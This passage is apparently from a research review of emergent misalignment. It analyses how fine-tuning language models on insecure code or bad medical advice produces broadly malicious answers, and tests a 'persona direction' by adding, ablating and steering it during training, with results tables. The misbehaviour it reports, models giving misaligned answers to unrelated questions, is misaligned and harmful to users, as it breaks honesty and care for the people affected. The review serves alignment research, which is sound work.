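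The value of 3.68 means that about 0.07% of the LoRA update's squared size lies along the persona direction P. The maximum is 5,120, for a rank-one update that writes only along P. They describe the update as strongly concentrated on P, which is true only relative to chance. The update could still have a large effect through that small component, but it is not close to a rank-one change along P.

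The concentration also disappears for v_C, where every model scored between 1.04 and 1.49. Drake and Eberstadt had predicted that v_C would show the same pattern as P. One possible reason for the difference is that P comes from the activations of LoRA-trained models. An adapter adds its output directions to those activations, by amounts that vary with the text, so a difference in means computed from them may partly recover the adapter's directions.

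LoRA and full fine-tuning differ in more than the rank of their updates. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2024) compared the singular vectors of weight matrices before and after training, in LLaMA2-7B and a smaller model. LoRA introduced *intruder dimensions*, which are new singular vectors with large singular values, nearly perpendicular to each of the original vectors, while full fine-tuning almost never did. In LLaMA2-7B, intruder dimensions persisted up to at least rank 256 but were absent from a rank-2,048 adapter trained on math.

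Shrinking the intruder dimensions restored much of the model's earlier ability to predict ordinary text, with little loss on the new task. The low-rank update had therefore caused side effects that the task didn't need, although Shuttleworth and colleagues didn't test for misalignment. They also found that the effective rank of the updates couldn't explain the differences in behavior.

### The proposed explanation

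Drake and Eberstadt propose that a small update has too little capacity to build a separate solution for writing insecure code, so training instead strengthens a persona direction that the model already has. This makes insecure code more likely but also causes misbehavior elsewhere. A larger update can produce a narrow solution that doesn't need the persona. They think that fitting openly harmful data, however, leads to broad misalignment even when the update has plenty of capacity.

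Some of the evidence fits. P already separates misaligned from aligned answers in the base model's activations, with an AUROC of about 0.89, so the direction predates instruction tuning. Before fine-tuning, pushing the instruction-tuned model's activations toward P lowers its loss on insecure code, with a slope of −0.52. After full fine-tuning, the slope is almost zero (−0.004). Full fine-tuning also shows no temporary misaligned phase. At eight checkpoints, starting at step 11 of 750, the misalignment rate never exceeded 0.75%.

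Other parts are weaker. The starting slope on secure code is −0.37, so most of the benefit of moving toward P isn't specific to insecure code. Drake and Eberstadt also say that higher ranks learned the narrow skill better, and one of their measures rises from 1.4% at rank 1 to 5.4% at rank 64. But insecure code made up 10.3% of coherent code at rank 1 and 10.2% at rank 64, so the higher-rank model may simply have written coherent code more often.

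They also tried to rule out the size of the update as the explanation. They penalized full fine-tuning for moving far from the original weights, and misalignment stayed at about 1% or less. They conclude that the structure of the update matters, not its size. However, even the weakest penalty cut the rate of insecure code from 9.9% to 1.1%, and stronger ones cut it to zero. Because these models barely learned the task, the experiment doesn't test whether a small update that did teach it would also cause misalignment.

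Changing the training prompts was more informative. Drake and Eberstadt kept the rank at 32 but presented the insecure code as a legitimate exercise the user had requested. Misalignment fell from about 5% to 0 out of 800 answers in each of three seeds. This supports the idea that training uses the persona when the persona helps fit the data. It also shows that capacity alone doesn't determine the outcome, since the adapter was the same size. The narrow behavior also became less frequent, falling from about 27% of coherent code to about 10%.

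### Adding and removing the direction

To test whether P can cause misalignment, Drake and Eberstadt took it from an instruction-tuned LoRA model and added it to the base model, which shared only the original pretraining. The base model then gave 71 misaligned answers out of 2,000, compared with 18 when they added a random direction of the same length and 11 when they left the model unmodified. In three further seeds, an average of 2.83% of answers were misaligned, compared with about 1.1% for random directions. A fourth seed had produced too few misaligned answers to estimate a direction.

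The effect also appeared on 20 questions not used to build P, where adding P gave a rate of 6.3%, compared with 3.4% for a random direction. Adding one direction can therefore raise the rate, but only to a few percent. Whether switching misalignment on has a causal dimension of one depends on the threshold. On the original questions, P would pass a threshold of 2% but fail one of 10%.

Whether a direction causes misaligned answers depends on the model it is added to as well as on the direction itself. In the original instruction-tuned model, adding P produced no misaligned answers out of 800, while adding v_C at the same length produced 11.5%. P comes from a fine-tuned version of that model, so a direction that separates misaligned answers after fine-tuning doesn't necessarily cause them before it. An experiment with P alone would have missed that v_C can cause misaligned answers in the original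 model.

For ablation they needed a model with more misalignment to remove, so they used one misaligned by full fine-tuning on bad medical advice. Projecting out that model's own persona direction in the most effective band of layers lowered its misalignment rate from 21.4% to 9.8% without changing coherence. Removing a random component of matched size left the rate at about 22%. Removing the persona direction from insecure code did not reduce the rate in the same kind of test, and neither did removing v_C.

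So, measured by this operation, the model's own direction accounts for about half of the misalignment. Ablating it in every layer lowered the rate to 3.1% but also reduced coherence, so that figure is hard to interpret. As with the language direction in Qwen, later layers may restore what a local ablation removes. The misalignment may also involve more than one direction. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that some sparse autoencoder features become less active in misaligned models, and that several of them can each realign those models when added back individually. Removing a harmful persona wouldn't restore a helpful one that training had weakened.

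### Steering away during training

If the persona direction causes misalignment, steering away from it during training might be expected to prevent the problem. Drake and Eberstadt subtracted it from the activations throughout full fine-tuning on bad medical advice, then stopped steering before they tested the model. Misalignment went up:

| Model | No steering | Steering away from the persona | Steering along a random direction |
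|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.2% | 49.7% | 15.5–19.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 19.2% | 28.4% | 12.0% |

The increase occurred in all three seeds for each model. A possible explanation is that training makes the weights offset the steering. Suppose fitting the data requires a component of 2 along the persona direction, and steering subtracts 3 during training. The weights must then supply 5, and all 5 remain once the steering stops. The same happens with a random direction, but a surplus there doesn't make answers malicious.

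On this reading, the experiment is another test of adding the direction, and it shows that extra movement along the direction causes misalignment, but not that the behavior needs only this direction. The 7B model's dose response fits this reading, with one seed's misalignment rate rising from 24.0% to 37.8% and then 51.2% as the steering grew stronger. But doubling the strength in the 32B model changed the rate from 33.5% to 31.3%, which doesn't fit.

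The arithmetic also suggests that adding a direction during training should prevent a trait, because the weight update then has to contribute less movement along that direction. Researchers call this *preventative steering*. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, tried it in three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Fine-tuning without steering gave trait scores of 89–100%. At the strongest steering setting, scores were still 28–76% for sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user) and 70–95% for hallucination. Adding one direction at one layer therefore didn't provide everything involved in producing these traits.

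Steering with the hallucination direction also affected other behavior. In Qwen2.5-7B, it cut the success rate of harmful requests from 72.3% to 4.4%, while hallucination fell only to 77.3%. Tang and colleagues note that training on the hallucination data had already weakened refusal, so the steering may mostly have counteracted that damage. Each setting had a single training run.

Drake and Eberstadt tried the same thing with insecure code, steering the model toward the persona during full fine-tuning. Misalignment stayed at 0.5%, the same as without steering, and they conclude that pushing a model along the direction during training isn't enough to create broad misalignment. But if the weights compensate as in the example above, we'd expect this result once the steering stops, even if steering along the direction can cause misalignment while it is applied.

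### General and narrow solutions

*Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (2026) compares two solutions that a model can learn from the same kind of harmful data: a general one that makes it misbehave everywhere, and a narrow one that makes it misbehave only on the training task. Each solution has its own linear representation. Ordinary fine-tuning leads to the general solution, while the narrow one requires an extra penalty during training, based on KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

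This conflicts with a simple version of the capacity account. If a linear representation is enough for the narrow solution, broad misalignment can't be explained by narrow misbehavior needing more dimensions. The general solution instead achieves a lower loss than the narrow one, withstands perturbations better and has more influence on the model's predictions for pretraining text. Capacity might still affect which solution ordinary training reaches, as Drake and Eberstadt propose for insecure code.

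The two papers also differ on how many general solutions there are. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* reports that models fine-tuned in different ways converge on the same linear representation of misalignment. Drake and Eberstadt compared persona directions from insecure code and from medical, financial and sports advice, after rescaling the activations so that ordinary variation was equal in every direction. The cosine similarity between the code and medical advice directions was 0.27, and the other five pairs ranged from 0.03 to 0.12. Similarities between directions from different training runs on the same insecure code were 0.75–0.84.

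Part of this disagreement may come from the choice of coordinates. The rescaling reduced the similarity between the financial and sports directions from 0.57 to 0.04. The steering experiments also showed that directions with a low cosine similarity can have similar effects on behavior. But ablating the direction from insecure code didn't reduce misalignment from medical advice, so the two weren't interchangeable in that model.

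The medical advice results are also harder to explain by limited capacity. Full fine-tuning could have changed every weight to fit a narrow solution, yet about 22% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were still misaligned. If a general solution had a lower loss than the narrow one, that would explain the result even with no shortage of rank.
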